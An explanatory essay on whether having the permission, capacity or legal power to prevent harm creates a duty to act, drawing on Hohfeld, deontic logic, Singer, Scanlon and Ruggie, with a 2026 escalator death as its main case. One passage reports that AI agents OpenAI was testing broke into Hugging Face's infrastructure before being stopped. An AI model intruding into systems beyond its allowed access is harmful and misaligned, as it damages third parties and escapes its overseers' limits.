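# Does a permission or power to intervene imply a duty to intervene?

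## What do permission, power and duty mean, and does one entail another?

Moral philosophers, lawyers and, more recently, people who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether someone who is free to prevent a harm, or has the legal authority to prevent it, fails in a duty by doing nothing. The accusation is usually "she could have stopped it", but "could" is ambiguous. It may mean that she had the practical ability to stop it, that no rule forbade her to, or that an order from her would have bound someone else.

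Capacity is the practical ability to do something, whether or not the law allows its use. A permission is the absence of a duty not to do something. A legal power is the ability to change someone's legal position by one's own act, as a regulator does by issuing a binding order. A duty is a requirement to do something or refrain from it, often owed to a particular person. Everyday English blurs these distinctions because "can", "may" and "has the right to" can each express more than one of them.

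### The escalator at Davis station

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, 40-year-old Steven McCluskey lost his footing near the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis, a subway station near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and his shirt tightened around his throat. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez reconstructs what happened next from press reports and the surveillance video. Riders went past for more than twenty minutes, some on the staircase alongside. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

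The trade magazine report *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, in Elevator World, says about twelve people walked by and the first emergency call came after roughly 18 minutes. Braddish, in *Escalator accident*, counts more than a dozen passers-by, and Perez puts the first call at about twenty minutes. These differences don't affect whether the riders were free to stop the machine, and they were. The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, has confirmed that any member of the public can press the red button in an emergency. Its spokesperson was commenting on a second accident at Davis, on 31 July, which Elevator World's *MBTA Escalator's Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) describes. A woman fell, her clothing caught, and a fellow rider pressed the button. The woman hurt her hand. The MBTA praised the rider,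 but that is little evidence of a duty to act, since people praise strangers both for doing what they had to do and for doing more.

The February riders had the capacity to stop the escalator, at least those who were near the button and understood what was happening. The button needs no key or training, and Perez describes pressing it as generally safe, though a needless stop can injure people on the steps. The riders also had permission, because no rule forbade them to press the button in an emergency. They had virtually no legal power, because pressing it changes the motion of the steps without changing anyone's rights or duties. By contrast, when an inspector with statutory authority to close the escalator issues her order, the operator comes under a duty to shut it down, even while the steps are still turning.

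The transit employee helps to show why it is an open question whether the riders had a duty. Suppose his job required him to stop the escalator in an emergency. He then had a duty, along with the same capacity and permission as the riders. His duty cannot have come from that capacity and permission, because he shared them with everyone else on the stairs.

Perez discusses the escalator alongside two AI incidents from the same summer that also show the difference between legal power and capacity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The order purported to impose a duty on Anthropic, but the department had to rely on the company to restrict access. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into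 the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it with its own defences. It had no official order, did not know who was behind the intrusion, and needed no legal power over anyone to stop it.

### Hohfeld's eight positions

Many lawyers clear up this kind of confusion with a framework that the American legal theorist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld published in two *Yale Law Journal* articles, in 1913 and 1917. The text reappeared in his posthumous book *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1919). The law professor Pierre Schlag, in *How to Do Things with Hohfeld* (2015), calls the 1913 article brilliant and compares reading it to chewing on sawdust.

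Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for at least four different things and slid from one to another in the middle of an argument. He replaced it with eight positions, each of which one person holds in relation to another. Anyone who holds a position must lack its opposite, and the other person must hold its correlative. In the table, X is the holder and Y is the other party. "Claim-right" means Hohfeld's "right" in the strict sense, and "privilege" is his word for a permission.

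| Position X holds | What it amounts to | Opposite (X lacks this) | Correlative (Y has this) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-right | Y owes X a duty | No-right | Duty |
| Privilege | X owes Y no duty to refrain | Duty (to refrain) | No-right |
| Duty | X owes it to Y to act, or to refrain | Privilege (to do otherwise) | Claim-right |
| No-right | X has no claim that Y act, or refrain | Claim-right | Privilege |
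| Legal power | X's act can change Y's legal position | Disability | Liability |
| Liability | Y's act can change X's legal position | Immunity | Legal power |
| Immunity | Y cannot change X's legal position | Liability | Disability |
| Disability | X cannot change Y's legal position | Legal power | Immunity |

*Rights* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) reports that the analysis is widely accepted, though some of its details are disputed, and gives the following examples. Someone who finds a shell on a beach has a privilege to pick it up. An employee has a claim-right to her wages, so her employer has a duty to pay them. A ship's captain has a legal power to order a midshipman to scrub the deck, and the midshipman has no duty to scrub it until the captain gives the order. United States citizens have an immunity against any attempt by Congress to make them kneel daily before a cross.

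In Hohfeld's terms, neither a privilege nor a legal power puts a duty on the person who holds it. If X has a claim-right, Y has a duty. If X has a privilege, Y merely has a no-right, which means Y has no ground for complaint when X goes ahead. If X has a legal power, Y has a liability, which means Y is exposed to a change but not yet required to do anything. A rider at Davis station therefore had a duty to press the button only if somebody, most obviously McCluskey, held a claim-right that she press it. That claim-right would not follow from her privilege or power to press the button, and common-law courts have mostly denied that such claim-rights exist between strangers.

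The present argument needs only the claim that the positions are distinct, so it would not be undermined even if the scheme were circular. *An Analytical Theory of Rights* (2024), a set of notes for a Pomona College philosophy course, raises the worry that rights and duties are defined only in terms of each other. Hohfeld more or less conceded this. He thought the basic relations too basic to define and tried to convey them through examples.

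A more serious limit is that the scheme cannot establish whether anyone has a duty. In a 1921 passage that Schlag quotes, Arthur Corbin, an early enthusiast, warned that being able to define rights and duties does not show whether they exist in a given case. To decide that, he wrote, judges turn to public policy, custom, business practice or some idea of justice. The table alone therefore cannot show whether the riders wronged McCluskey.

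### A permission removes only one duty

Hohfeld's table lists duty as the opposite of privilege, but he warned that a privilege to do something rules out only a duty not to do it. A person can therefore have both a privilege and a duty to do the same thing. In Hohfeld's example, a landowner, X, has the privilege of walking on to his own land because he has no duty to stay off it. If X then contracts with Y to go on to the land, he has, towards Y, both the privilege of entering and the duty to enter. He no longer has the privilege, towards Y, of staying out.

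A privilege to enter, then, is the absence of a duty to stay out, and it leaves open whether there is a duty to enter. Likewise, "the rider may press the stop button" means that she has no duty not to press it, but leaves open whether she must. Neither "she must" nor "she need not" follows from "she may". The second mistake is easier to miss, because in conversation "you may leave" usually conveys that staying is fine too. The Pomona College notes use the term "bilateral privilege" for the freedom both to do something and not to do it, which makes the act optional. In another example from the notes, children have a right to attend school and also a duty to attend, so their attendance is permissible but not optional.

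A person can have a permission or duty in relation to one person but not another. Hohfeld illustrated this with another jurist's example of a shrimp salad. X owns the salad and promises Y never to eat it. X loses the privilege of eating it in relation to Y but keeps it in relation to everyone else. So the question of whether the rider had a duty is incomplete unless it specifies to whom. Under an employment contract, a station cleaner on the way to a shift might owe the transit authority a duty to press the button without owing McCluskey anything under that contract.

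Hohfeld used the salad example again to show a mistake in Lord Lindley's reasoning in *Quinn v. Leathem*, a leading English case. Suppose the salad's owners tell X that he may eat it if he can, but don't promise to keep out of his way. X does no wrong by eating the salad, but the owners may still hold on to the dish because his liberty puts no duty on them. Lord Lindley inferred from a man's liberty to deal with others that everyone has a general duty not to prevent him. Hohfeld called this a non sequitur. He thought that whether the law ought to add such a duty was a question of justice and policy, to be argued on its merits. Schlag treats inferences of this kind as an abuse of deduction. Inferring a bystander's duty from a bystander's liberty is the same sort of mistake, except that the new duty falls on the person who has the liberty.

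### Legal powers, with and without permission to use them

Hohfeld also distinguished a legal power from the physical ability to do what is needed to exercise it, such as signing a deed, and from the privilege of doing those things. A person can have any of these without the others. A legal power looks more promising than a permission as a source of duty because it usually comes with an office or a role.

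A person can have a power without having permission to use it. For example, if X owns land and has contracted with Y not to sell it to Z, X still has the legal power to make Z the owner. Using that power would breach his duty to Y, but he has the duty precisely because he still has a power he could misuse.

In other cases the holder of a power is permitted to use it but has no duty to do so. Suppose A writes to B, offering to sell a piece of land for ten thousand dollars. Once the letter arrives, B has the power to bind both of them to a sale by posting an acceptance. If the land is worth fifteen thousand, Hohfeld reckoned, B's position is worth about five thousand dollars. B might be foolish to let the offer lapse, but would not breach a duty by doing so. Most everyday powers are of this kind. The owner of a bicycle, for example, may give it away or abandon it, but need not do either.

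Sometimes a person who has a power also has a duty to use it. Hohfeld lists a sheriff's power to sell a debtor's property under a writ of execution. The writ is also a court's command to the sheriff, so he must carry out the sale. Similarly, X, who has contracted to sell his land to Y, has the power to transfer it and owes Y a duty to do so. The court's command and the contract explain these duties, not the power itself. Without them, the power to sell is the same kind of power as B's power over Whiteacre.

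People often mistake a liability to acquire a duty for the duty itself. An old Virginia statute made men between certain ages "liable to serve as jurors". Hohfeld read this as giving them no duty to serve, only a liability that would become a duty once the parties and the court officers took the steps needed to call a particular man. He analysed innkeepers in the same way, against the usual view that they owe a standing duty to the whole public. On his account, an innkeeper has a duty to take a traveller in only once the traveller exercises a legal power by applying properly and offering payment. The distinction matters for anyone who is "on call". It also points to one uncontroversial way a permission can become a duty, which is that someone with the legal power to order the act does so. For example, the midshipman who was free to leave the deck alone loses that freedom when the captain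 gives the order.

### The logic of "may" and "must"

All this can be put more exactly. Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out its standard system. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p". The other notions follow by definition:

- P(p), "it is permissible that p", means not-O(not-p).
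- "It is impermissible that p" means O(not-p).
- "It is optional that p" means not-O(p) and not-O(not-p), which comes to the same thing as P(p) and P(not-p).

The definition of P expresses Hohfeld's point about privileges in symbols, but leaves out who owes what to whom. On the traditional picture, every act is exactly one of obligatory, optional or impermissible. Permissible acts are those that are either obligatory or optional, so we can know that an act is permissible without knowing whether it is obligatory.

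A duty to do something does entail a permission to do it. Standard deontic logic includes an axiom that duties do not conflict: if O(p), then not-O(not-p). Since P(p) is defined as not-O(not-p), this means that O(p) entails P(p).

One consistent situation in which P(p) is true and O(p) is false is enough to show that the converse fails. Logicians describe such situations using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might go. A world is acceptable if everything obligatory gets done in it. O(p) is true if p holds in all the acceptable worlds, and P(p) is true if p holds in at least one. The only requirement is that there always be some acceptable world.

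Two worlds are enough. In w1 the rider presses the button, and in w2 she walks on. Let both be acceptable, whichever one is actual, and let p be "the rider presses the button".

| | w1: she presses | w2: she walks on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the world acceptable? | yes | yes | |
| Is p true there? | yes | no | |
| P(p): p in at least one acceptable world | yes | | true |
| O(p): p in every acceptable world | | no | false |

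The model satisfies every rule of the logic, so the rules do not let us derive O(p) from P(p). A person can therefore think, without contradicting herself, that the rider was free to press and that walking past McCluskey was acceptable, though she may still be wrong about morality or law.

Permission without duty requires at least two acceptable worlds. If only one world were acceptable, whatever held in some acceptable world would hold in all of them, and permission and duty would coincide. This would happen under a moral theory that requires people always to bring about the best outcome available to them. Ties aside, such a theory leaves one acceptable course of action in any situation, so every permissible act is also a duty. Someone could therefore argue from "may" to "must" by claiming that morality never leaves people more than one acceptable option. That position is coherent but very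 demanding, and it is a substantive moral theory that doesn't follow from the meaning of "permission" alone.

A general rule that permissions entail duties produces contradictory duties whenever an act is optional. The walker on the beach may pick up the shell, and she may also leave it where it is. Under the rule, she therefore has a duty to pick it up, O(p), and a duty to leave it, O(not-p). We can avoid this contradiction only by denying that any act is optional. It would then be either compulsory or forbidden to take a particular empty seat in the cinema, or to paint one's bedroom red.

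A defender of the rule cannot save it by accepting that duties can conflict. Some philosophers do think they can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontic logic counts the no-conflict axiom among the contestable ones. But if an act is optional, then P(not-p) is true. P(not-p) means not-O(not-not-p), which is just not-O(p). The rule derives O(p) from P(p), so it contradicts this directly, even without the axiom.

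One of the standard system's faults bears on rescue. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man, Jones, who ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. And he does not go. These four statements are consistent and none follows from another, yet every straightforward translation into the standard system either makes them contradictory or makes one of them redundant. The system therefore cannot properly represent duties that arise when someone breaches another duty, such as a duty to phone for help after failing to help in person. Logicians have responded with operators for conditional duty, which let a duty depend on circumstances but do not make the inference from P(p) to O(p) valid.

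### Silence and explicit permission

A sceptic may object that a permission has no consequences if it is only the absence of a prohibition, but that perhaps one that somebody has deliberately granted does. The operator installed and marked the stop button at Davis station, as the law requires, so that people would use it.

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave the distinction between weak and strong permission its standard form in *Norm and Action* (1963), in the chapter available online as *The Analysis of Norms* in the Gifford Archives. He had earlier treated permission as the mere absence of prohibition, but came to regard that as a serious error. He argued that nobody can list every possible act in advance, because new kinds of act keep appearing as skills and institutions change, so there will always be many acts that a lawgiver has never considered. He called an act weakly permitted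 if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if the lawgiver's norms also cover it. Roughly, an act is strongly permitted when the authority has considered it and decided to allow it, although the permission may also follow from other norms without the authority noticing.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) illustrates strong and weak permission with a set of rules that permits people to keep cats, and also permits them not to, but doesn't mention bobcats. Keeping a cat is strongly permitted and keeping a bobcat only weakly. According to that paper, legal logic usually counts an action as strongly permitted if the rules entail that it is permitted, and as weakly permitted if they merely fail to entail that it is prohibited. In law, strong permissions serve mostly as exceptions to general bans. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) gives the examples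 of permission to enter a restricted area and permission to use protected personal data. The stop button is plausibly another such exception, assuming passengers may not ordinarily interfere with a station's machinery.

The Davis riders certainly had a weak permission, and very probably a strong one, because a marked emergency button is hard to understand except as permission to press it in an emergency. The neighbouring City of Cambridge and the MBTA made that permission explicit later, Cambridge in June with *Escalator Safety* (2026) and the MBTA in August.

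Strong permission entails weak permission, as *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) sets out formally, but neither entails a duty. The cat rules strongly permit keeping a cat and strongly permit not keeping one. If strong permission entailed a duty, everyone under those rules would have to keep a cat and also not keep one. This version of the argument relies on the no-conflict axiom, because strong permission is not defined through O. Von Wright made the same observation about norms in general, that an authority can permit both doing and not doing something without contradiction, but cannot command both.

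Von Wright also asked what a strong permission adds. At its weakest, a strong permission is a toleration, in which the authority declares that it will not interfere. If the authority also prohibits other people from hindering the act, the holder has what he called a right. If it also commands others to enable the act, the holder has what he called a claim. Even a claim does not oblige the holder to act. If a constitution grants a right to work in this strongest sense, employers have a duty to find jobs for citizens, but it does not follow that citizens have to take them. Similarly, other passengers ought not to block the rider's hand, and the operator has to mark the stop button so that she can find it, but these duties are meant to let her press the button and do not require her to.

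The Cambridge guidance is safety advice from a city to the travelling public, although it uses the imperative to tell people to press the button and call 911 in an emergency. Von Wright distinguished advice, recommendations and warnings from commands. A reader who ignores the guidance may be acting badly but is not disobeying an order, so the guidance is not a counterexample.

Some organisations start from the opposite default and treat whatever they have not permitted as forbidden. Von Wright noticed that this rule fails without restrictions, because if nobody has permitted either doing an act or omitting it, both are forbidden. The workable version forbids only doing the act. Under that version, a technician with no express authority to halt a machine has a duty not to halt it, and an express permission removes that duty. She is then in the same position as the Davis riders. The permission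 alone does not make her responsible for halting the machine, so a manager who wants her to have that duty must impose it separately.

### What ability contributes

A duty to act entails the ability to act, just as it entails permission, but having the ability does not entail the duty. In a later chapter, *Norms and Existence* in the Gifford Archives, von Wright defended the principle, usually credited to Kant, that "ought" entails "can". His example is a soldier whose officer orders him to swim across a river. If the soldier really cannot swim, a court martial may punish him for insolence, or for never having learnt, but it cannot properly punish him for disobeying, because a person can disobey an order only if he could have obeyed it.

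"Can" here means general ability, not success on a particular occasion. Otherwise, anyone who tried to obey an order and failed would never have been under that order. So a person who knows how to shut a system down does not escape a duty to try just because the attempt might fail.

Incapacity is a defence against the charge of failing in a duty, and proof of capacity removes that defence without proving that the duty existed. The video from Davis station shows people walking past a marked button, which rebuts any claim that they were unable to stop the escalator. It does not establish that they owed it to McCluskey to stop it. Weak permission does not even require ability. Von Wright pointed out that if permission is merely the absence of a prohibition, then people are permitted to do everything they are unable to do.

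### The missing premise

What would complete the argument against the riders? Something like this:

1. The rider was able to stop the escalator, and she was permitted to.
2. If a person can save someone from grave danger by a permissible act that costs her almost nothing, she has a duty to do it.
3. McCluskey was in grave danger, and pressing the button would have cost her almost nothing.
4. So the rider had a duty to press the button.

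The argument is valid or nearly so. Its second line states a kind of conditional duty that the standard logic cannot express. Logicians use the term "factual detachment" for the step from such a conditional and the facts to an actual duty. They disagree about whether this step is always safe, because in cases like that of Jones, combining it freely with other plausible rules yields contradictory duties. But almost anyone who rejects the conclusion would instead reject the second line, say that it holds in morals but not in law, or ask how much risk and doubt "almost nothing" allows for.

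For the transit employee, the second line would refer to the job he had accepted, and it would not need to say how great the danger was or how small the burden of intervening. For the sheriff it would refer to a court's command, and for a seller of land, to a contract. Every inference from a permission or a power to a duty needs some premise of this kind, which neither logic nor the meaning of the words can supply. The dispute is over which of these premises are true.

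## Does being able to prevent serious harm create a moral duty?

The argument against the riders at Davis station needed a premise linking what they could do to what they had to do. Many philosophers have defended one. The best-known version came out of the refugee crisis of 1971, when a cyclone, a civil war and chronic poverty had made at least nine million people from East Bengal destitute. Keeping them alive for a year would cost £464 million, by the estimate that Peter Singer, in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), reported, and donors had given about £65 million. Singer thought that people in rich countries were failing in a duty, and argued roughly as follows:

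1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If a person can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, she ought to do it.
3. Affluent people can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, and what they would give up is not of comparable importance.
4. So affluent people ought to give.

The second line is the strong form of Singer's principle. In the weak form, the duty holds only if the harm is *very* bad and preventing it means sacrificing nothing morally significant. Singer thought the weak form was enough to establish a duty to aid Bengal. He illustrated it with an adult who walks past a shallow pond, sees a child drowning and can wade in to save the child, sacrificing only clean clothes. The premise about the stop button is weaker still, because the rider would not have had to make even that small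 sacrifice.

### Other routes from capacity to duty

T. M. Scanlon reached a more moderate principle, which he called the Rescue Principle, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under this principle, it is wrong to leave someone in a desperate situation when helping would take only a slight or moderate sacrifice. In Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. The person in trouble could reasonably reject a rule that allowed others not to help, because their objection to it would be very weighty and the potential helpers' objection to a stricter rule would be much lighter.

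Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), started from duties that almost everyone accepts:

1. People have special duties to their children, friends, patients and clients.
2. What best explains these duties is that the other person's interests depend on what they do. Promises and consent explain them less well.
3. A stranger's interests can depend on someone's choices in the same way.
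4. So people have duties to protect strangers who are vulnerable to their choices, and the more they can affect the stranger's interests, the stronger the duty.

The second premise looks too broad. A man whose happiness depends on a woman accepting his proposal is vulnerable to her choice, but she has no duty to marry him. Vulnerability seems to matter only when the interest at stake is one that other people ought to protect, and we would need a separate account of which interests those are. Staying alive is an obvious candidate, so the objection does little to excuse the riders.

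Hans Jonas was worried about what modern technology can do to nature and to future generations. His model of responsibility in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) is a newborn baby. Its existence is valuable, it will die without care, and its parents have the power to care for it. Jonas concluded that they are responsible for it, whether or not they agreed to be and whether or not it can ever return their care. He thought that anyone who has something valuable and perishable in their power is responsible for it in the same way. He reversed the Kantian order of "ought" and "can" by arguing that people ought because they act, and act because they can. On this formula, the duty depends on using power as well as having it, and Jonas's main examples are of power already in use, such as industry that is already altering the atmosphere. A passer-by who has not yet acted is a less natural fit,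 though the example of the baby suggests that Jonas would have included her.

Amartya Sen's version in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) is more cautious:

1. Some people have the power to make a change that they can see will reduce injustice.
2. Having that power gives them a strong reason to make the change, even if the people who benefit could never do anything for them.
3. So obligations can run in one direction, from the powerful to the powerless, without any bargain for mutual benefit.

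Sen used the Buddha's example of a mother who has reason to care for her child because she can do things for the child that it can't do for itself. *Why Justice?* (Den Uyl and Rasmussen, 2013) quotes and criticises a sentence in which Sen wrote that obligations "can follow unidirectionally" from effective power, a weaker claim than that they must. Sen generally thought such power created an obligation to give serious thought to helping, and allowed that other commitments might outweigh it. Someone who glanced at McCluskey and never considered the button would have breached even this obligation.

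### The case against

Some people resist a duty to prevent harm because they give priority to duties not to cause it. Philippa Foot pointed out in a 1967 article that most people in rich countries let strangers starve, and that this is very different from sending them poisoned food. A person can also usually fulfil all duties not to harm at once by keeping still, while duties to help compete for the same time and money. But Foot also thought there was something wrong with people for letting the strangers starve, and a duty to help can exist even if the duty not to harm is stricter. Clearing the riders of any duty would require denying that there are duties to help strangers, which few philosophers do. Jan Narveson, who does deny it, holds that the adult who leaves the child in the pond has done nothing wrong, though even he thinks it a very bad thing to do.

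The priority of not harming limits what a person may do to help. Singer built such a limit into his principle by counting "doing something that is wrong in itself" as a sacrifice. Rescues that harm third parties raise separate problems.

Another objection is that some good deeds are optional, or what philosophers call supererogatory. In 1958, J. O. Urmson gave the example of a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. If everyone who can prevent a death has a duty to do so, the soldier only did his duty and comrades who held back were at fault, which seems absurd. Singer replied that he had never denied that some good acts are optional, only that giving to famine relief is one of them when the money would otherwise go on fashionable clothes. The grenade example shows that a rescue can be optional when it requires a large enough sacrifice, and Singer's weak principle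 already allows for that.

Henry Sidgwick and, later, Urmson also worried that a very demanding moral code would lead people to abandon all of it, including the ban on murder. Singer regarded this as an empirical matter and thought a general breakdown unlikely. He added that the worry bears only on what people should require of each other, not on what they ought to do themselves.

The demandingness objection is that a principle cannot be right if it takes over a person's life, and Singer's principle comes close to doing so. He accepted that, given the state of the world, people ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering", and that they might have to give until giving more would harm them as much as it helped others. He thought this counted against ordinary standards of behaviour rather than against his argument.

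A better reply than accepting the result is to challenge how the demandingness objection counts burdens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes this challenge. Suppose morality requires someone to give up her life to save two others. The requirement is demanding because she would die. Now suppose morality permits her to refuse, so that the two die. Nobody who presses the objection counts their deaths as making the permission too demanding on them. The objector must therefore already believe that what morality requires a person to bear matters in a way that what it permits her to let happen to others does not. If so, the objection assumes the priority of not harming instead of independently supporting it, and gives someone who doubts that priority no reason to accept it.

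Bernard Williams argued that a person who must drop whatever she is doing each time she could do more good elsewhere cannot really have projects or commitments of her own. Den Uyl and Rasmussen object to Sen on similar grounds. They think he relies on an impersonal idea of impartiality that leaves out what is individual and personal in a good human life.

In *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, Garrett Cullity tries to derive a limit on the duty to help from what helpers must take for granted. Saving a stranger's life matters partly because she can then have friendships, a family and interests of her own. If it were wrong to pursue such things while other people are in need, it would be odd to have a duty to help her pursue them. But there plainly is a duty to save her, so it cannot be wrong for her or her rescuer to pursue them. This is a good argument against Singer's most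 extreme conclusion, but it doesn't settle how much of her own life the rescuer may keep, and it doesn't support someone who refuses to help when helping only takes pressing a button.

### A cheap rescue, a costly rescue and an endless series

These positions differ when the sacrifice required of the rescuer changes. In the easy rescue, someone only has to press the stop button. In the rescue that requires a great sacrifice, the adult at the pond can save the child but will certainly lose a leg. In the endless series, a different child falls into a pond beside her home every half-hour, and each rescue takes her half an hour.

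| Principle | The stop button | The rescue that costs a leg | A child every half-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, strong form | Duty | Duty, unless a leg is comparable to a life | Duty until her losses are comparable to what she prevents |
| Singer, weak form | Duty | No answer | Duty, if each half-hour counts separately |
| Scanlon's Rescue Principle | Duty | No duty under this principle | Duty until her past sacrifices add up to too much |
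| Duties not to harm only | No duty | No duty | No duty |

In the cheap case, the view that people have only duties not to harm stands alone, and this is the main evidence against it.

Losing a leg is morally significant, so the weak form's condition for a duty isn't met. But the weak form doesn't specify when there is no duty, so it leaves open whether someone must lose a leg to save a child. The strong form implies that she must, which most people find too harsh. In *How Much for the Child?*, Barry and Øverland (2012) use this objection against Singer's argument as a whole. Singer's critics usually look for some difference between a child in front of you and a child dying of poverty far away. Barry and Øverland challenge an assumption those critics had accepted, that a person must make a very large sacrifice even for the child in front of her. They argue that she ordinarily has to make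 only a moderate one. If they are right, the comparison with the pond cannot show that she must make a very large sacrifice for any one distant child.

It doesn't limit the endless series, however, because each rescue in the series requires only a small sacrifice. Samuel Scheffler's 1982 proposal that people may give their own interests extra weight, a popular way of protecting their projects, fails here too. In a simple version, the rescuer may refuse when *M* × *c* is greater than *b*, where *c* is her sacrifice, *b* is the benefit to the other person, and *M* is a number above one. If *M* is 100, half an hour counts as fifty hours, which is still trivial next to a child's life. For *n* rescues, the comparison is between *M* × *nc* and *nb*, and the *n* cancels. So if she must perform one rescue, she must perform all of them, until each further half-hour is a greater sacrifice than the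 last because she has run out of sleep or lost her job.

Scanlon's principle limits the total sacrifice it demands by taking earlier sacrifices into account. If the limit were ten hours a week, she would have to save twenty children a week, at half an hour each. The twenty-first would be in the same danger and take just as long to save, but she would be allowed to walk past. It is hard to believe that anyone standing at the edge of the water may do that, but it is also hard to believe that she must spend every waking hour there for the rest of her life. No principle in the table avoids both results except by dropping the duty to rescue altogether.

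The puzzle has less force when each rescue takes almost no effort. A commuter who had already stopped twenty escalators that week would have spent perhaps a minute doing so, and would have no excuse for ignoring the next one. The total burden becomes heavy if she has to stand by the escalator and watch for accidents. A duty to respond to danger that one happens to notice is much easier to defend than a duty to keep looking for it.

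### When several people could act

McCluskey lay near about a dozen people who could have helped him. Singer denied that the presence of other potential helpers reduces anyone's obligation, and asked whether an adult is less obliged to save the drowning child because other adults are standing around the pond doing nothing. He also considered a more careful version of the argument, which holds that nobody has to give more than £5 because there would be enough for the refugees if everyone in similar circumstances gave that much. Singer replied that because the premise is hypothetical, it shows only that nobody would have to give more than £5 if everyone else gave £5, which they won't.

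Whether a person has a duty to help can depend on what others have done or will probably do. Once one rider presses the button, the others no longer have any duty to press it. Singer noted that people who give after a relief fund is nearly full are not in the same circumstances as people who gave earlier. Problems arise when everyone acts, or holds back, because of a false belief about what the others have done or will do. A rider who reasonably but wrongly thought that somebody had already called for help is less to blame than one who knew that nobody had.

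Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, lists the usual conditions for a duty of rescue. The need must be urgent, and the helper must have the ability and opportunity to help at only a modest sacrifice. A trained first-aider with a kit has the ability to treat crash victims, but she only has the opportunity if she is there when a crash happens. Wood notes that some philosophers add a further condition, that nobody else is in a better position to help. This is a sensible way to decide who should act first, but it works badly as a condition for having any duty at all. If the strongest swimmer at a pond walks away from someone drowning, the second strongest can't excuse herself on the grounds that he was better placed to help.

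The person who caused the danger usually has the first duty to help, and should accept a greater sacrifice than a stranger would have to. If a man pushes the child into the pond, he ought to go in even if the water is dangerous. If he runs away instead, the child needs the passer-by's help just as much. She may have a grievance against him for leaving the rescue to her, but that doesn't justify refusing to help the child.

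Philosophers disagree most about whether a person must do more when others do nothing. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argued that nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone did their part. Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska have defended duties to take up the slack. By Singer's figures, the refugees were about £399 million short, which eighty million people could have covered by giving £5 each. If only eight million had given, each would have had to give about £50 to cover it.

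Suppose two children are drowning in a pond and two adults are there, each able to save both, but one adult leaves. On Murphy's view, the other has done her share once she has pulled out one child. Here that looks wrong, since saving the second child would be little harder than saving the first. Fair shares make more sense in the endless series, where doing what everyone else fails to do would take up her whole life. So it seems reasonable that others' inaction enlarges a person's share as long as the enlarged share is still a small burden, and that complaints about fairness gain weight as the burden grows.

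In other cases nobody can help alone. Wood discusses an example from the legal philosopher Michael Moore, in which customers in a bar watched a rape and did nothing. Wood argues that each customer had a duty to try to get the others to act, even if no single customer could have stopped it. Goodin similarly held that when a person's safety depends on what several people do, those people have a duty to organise themselves. Each individual in such a case has a duty to try, but not to succeed, since success doesn't depend on her alone.

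### Does a company's leverage make it responsible?

A version of this dispute has shaped international standards for business. In 2000 the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies, urged its members to support human rights within their "sphere of influence". The Compact drew this sphere as a set of circles, with employees at the centre and suppliers, the marketplace, the community and governments further out. In 2003 draft UN norms used the same phrase to mark the limits of companies' legal obligations. The UN then appointed the political scientist John Ruggie as special representative on business and human rights, and part of his job was to clarify what the phrase meant.

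In *Clarifying the Concepts of "Sphere of influence" and "Complicity"* (2008), Ruggie concluded that a company's sphere of influence could not be the basis for its responsibility. He separated two meanings of "influence". Impact is the harm that a company's own activities or relationships are causing. Leverage is its ability to sway others who are causing harm or could prevent it. Companies are responsible for their impact, but basing responsibility on leverage, he wrote, "requires assuming, in moral philosophy terms, that 'can implies ought'".

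Ruggie had several objections to the assumption that influence alone makes companies responsible. Companies would become answerable for abuses in which they played no part. They would also have to push governments around, and his main 2008 report to the UN Human Rights Council states: "Nor is it desirable to have companies act whenever they have influence". A state might also deliberately neglect its duties in the hope that a rich company would give in to public pressure and do the work instead. Ruggie did not object to asking companies to use their influence voluntarily, only to "attributing responsibility to them on that basis alone".

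The words "on that basis alone" leave room for the reply that Stepan Wood, a law professor, later made. Wood agrees that "can" does not imply "ought". If it did, a prosperous Canadian company with no operations, suppliers, shareholders or customers in Cambodia would be responsible for improving the lives of Cambodian children. But he thinks that leverage can be one source of responsibility, even for a company that has contributed nothing to the harm, when four conditions hold:

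- The company has a morally significant connection to the victims or to the people abusing them.
- It can make an appreciable difference, alone or together with others.
- It can do so at an acceptable cost.
- The threat to human rights is substantial.

These are the conditions for rescue, plus a prior connection. A duty to rescue can fall on a total stranger, so it is reasonably limited to emergencies where helping takes little sacrifice. Wood argues that when a prior connection limits who is responsible, the other conditions can be looser. The company may have to act at greater expense, with a lower chance of success and against a less dramatic threat. The responsibility also comes in degrees, and it requires reasonable efforts, not a guaranteed result. In one of his examples, a Norwegian oil company operating in Nigeria has no responsibility to protest when a court in another part of the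 country sentences a woman to death by stoning, if the company has no ties to that area, the case or the parties. But a company does have a responsibility to use its leverage if security forces kill one of its long-standing employees over his politics, even though the killing has nothing to do with its business.

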